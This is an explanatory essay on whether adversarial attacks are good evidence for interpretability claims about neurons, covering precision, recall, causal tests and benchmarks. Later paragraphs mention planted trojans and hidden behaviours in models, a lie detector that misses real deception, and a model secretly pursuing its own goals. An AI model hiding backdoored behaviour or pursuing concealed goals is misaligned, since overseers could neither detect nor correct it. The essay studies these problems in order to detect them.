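Vague descriptions allow a less obvious kind of selection. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of a large set of automatic neuron descriptions. One was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. A researcher can count a successful attack with pasta as support for the description, but dismiss a failed one by deciding that pasta was never included. Writing down beforehand which foods count would prevent this. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing ordinary language with something that has exact rules, such as a programming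 language. The logical formulas that Mu and Andreas used are more exact than ordinary language, though they still depend on what people meant by the labels.

### What a failed attack means

In the invented example, the attack fails with probability 0.4 if the interpretation is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. Someone who was 50% confident in the interpretation should drop to about 36% after a failed attack. The change is fairly small because an attack can fail for several reasons even when the interpretation is correct.

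- The unit's weight may be too small. If the correct class leads by 4 points and the unit's weight on the target is 0.01, its activation would have to rise by 400. The unit may detect exactly what the description says and never come close to that.
- Other units may compensate. Added content can activate units that support the original class, or later layers can cancel part of the change.
- The content may be badly rendered, or too small for the model to recognise.

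If an attack based on a correct description has an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of these three problems, it works only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time. A string of failures across different objects and photographs would still count against the interpretation, but two or three failures would be weak evidence.

Failures become much more informative when the researcher records the unit's activation. Suppose a unit responds to 95% of clear pictures of a concept if its description is right, and 10% if it is wrong. A clear picture that doesn't activate the unit then counts against the description by 0.90 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. The model's final answer alone gave less than 2 to 1. (These numbers are invented too, but the final answer will usually be the weaker test of a detection claim, because it depends on so many other things.)

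### What even a good attack leaves open

Suppose an attack has passed every check, and dollar signs do fool CLIP by activating the finance neuron. This shows that dollar signs are sufficient to activate the neuron in those photographs, but not what else activates it, which an attacker has no reason to find out.

Huang and colleagues measured this missing part for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They took automatic descriptions that GPT-4 had written in earlier work by Bills and colleagues, and treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on all the texts that fit the description and on no others. This gives two scores:

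$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

Precision and recall have the opposite meanings here from those in the study of French triggers, because the description is now the predictor, whereas in that study the latent was the detector. The researchers sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with the best-scoring descriptions. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so even among the best descriptions, about a third of the texts that matched a description didn't activate the neuron, and half of the texts that did activate it didn't match the description.

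An attacker writes only texts that fit the description, so attacks give some information about precision and none about recall. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. An attack using Wednesday could succeed without revealing either error.

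The descriptions had looked good because of how GPT-4's score works. It uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, but the score will reveal this only if one of the random texts happens to contain "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance is

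$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

An attacker who tried "2001" would find the mistake at once. Attacks are useful here because attackers deliberately write texts that are rare in the data.

Successful attacks provide much less evidence that an interpretation holds on ordinary inputs. Haklay and colleagues studied an attention head in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Someone who tried a few prompts could easily have found one where the head behaved as described and built a convincing demonstration from it.

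A successful attack also does not show how a unit arrives at its response. A neuron might respond to dollar signs because it combines evidence about money, or because it has one detector for piggy banks and an unrelated one for a repeated S shape. The same attack would work in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to try other currency symbols and rows of plain S's, or trace which earlier units feed into the neuron.

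### Whether attacks should be a standard for interpretability

Casper and colleagues argue that interpretations should be judged by whether they make useful predictions. "Simply developing an interpretation, however, is easy," they write, and they count an interpretation as valid if it lets a person predict which natural objects will make a model fail. Their later trojan benchmark shows why such tests are needed. Besides the nine methods in the human trial, it covered 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's answer. These highlights can look like explanations even if they contain no information about the model. On images that contained the planted trigger, most of the 16 methods struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

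*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes a similar view. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from these measurements about whether the latents were useful. It learned more by testing its prediction that classifiers built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that the prediction was mostly false. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, and says the task can be a falsifiable prediction when the goal is understanding. An attack derived beforehand from a feature's description is a prediction of this kind.

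*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard. Claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a method should find the same mechanism each time it is run and after small disturbances. Most hand-made attacks don't meet the reproducibility requirement because they use only one photograph and one model.

Huang and colleagues want descriptions to pass direct tests of precision, recall and causal effect. For the causal tests, they chose tasks that the model always got right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as replacing those of random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations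 matched the concept in the test inputs did much better, so the model did contain neurons with the right effects, but selecting by description missed them. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

This is a strong objection to relying on attacks alone. A person could use "years" as a description, write a sentence about years that misleads GPT-2 XL, and be entirely wrong about which neurons were responsible. Huang and colleagues treat even one task on which the swaps work as predicted as strong evidence for a description, and each failed task lowers their confidence in it. But passing one task requires much more than one successful attack, because the swap has to work for every pair of inputs.

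Defenders of attacks can reply that precision and recall depend on the test texts. Huang and colleagues had a language model write 20 words or phrases for each description, which is a reasonable sample of obvious examples but unlikely to include strange ones. The dataset with no ball pits in dining rooms had the same limitation. Attacks are also closer to what many people want from interpretability, which is to learn how a model will fail. Low recall hardly matters if a description leads to the discovery of a dangerous failure.

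Both sides argue from usefulness, though with different uses in mind. Huang and colleagues defend their causal test partly on the practical ground that somebody who used GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by choosing at random. It seems best to require the direct tests for any claim about a particular unit, since they take few resources, and to use attacks to test predictions about inputs that no dataset contains.

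Other critics doubt the tasks themselves. If interpretability methods compete on how many failures they find, researchers will get better at finding the kinds of failures the benchmark contains. The DeepMind team warns of this with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real deception. The equivalent for attacks would be to look only for units with strange mixtures of concepts, because those are the easiest to exploit.

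When a fault is planted, the training method also affects how hard it is to detect. Szablewski and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were usually much harder to detect in a model that had learned them by imitating another model, even though the behaviours appeared about as often. They also checked whether an investigator could guess the behaviour from a model's ordinary answers alone, and left some models out of their main results because this was too easy. Without that check, a tool could get credit for finding a behaviour that was already obvious from those answers. The DeepMind team holds work on models with planted behaviours to a higher standard because such models may have quirks that natural ones lack.

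Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), including Casper, stress the need for benchmarks that show whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that the field still has no widely accepted benchmarks and leaves open whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Without a ground truth, researchers can still compare methods by how well they predict behaviour, but better predictions wouldn't prove that an explanation describes what happens inside the model.

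In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of understanding the mechanisms themselves. His main reason is that two hypotheses about a model often predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals might behave just like one that isn't. He compares working without this understanding to debugging a program by printing messages, which can take many experiments, when a debugger would show what the program is doing. Like a printed message, an attack that records only the model's answer can rule out some hypotheses, but it can't show which units produced the answer.
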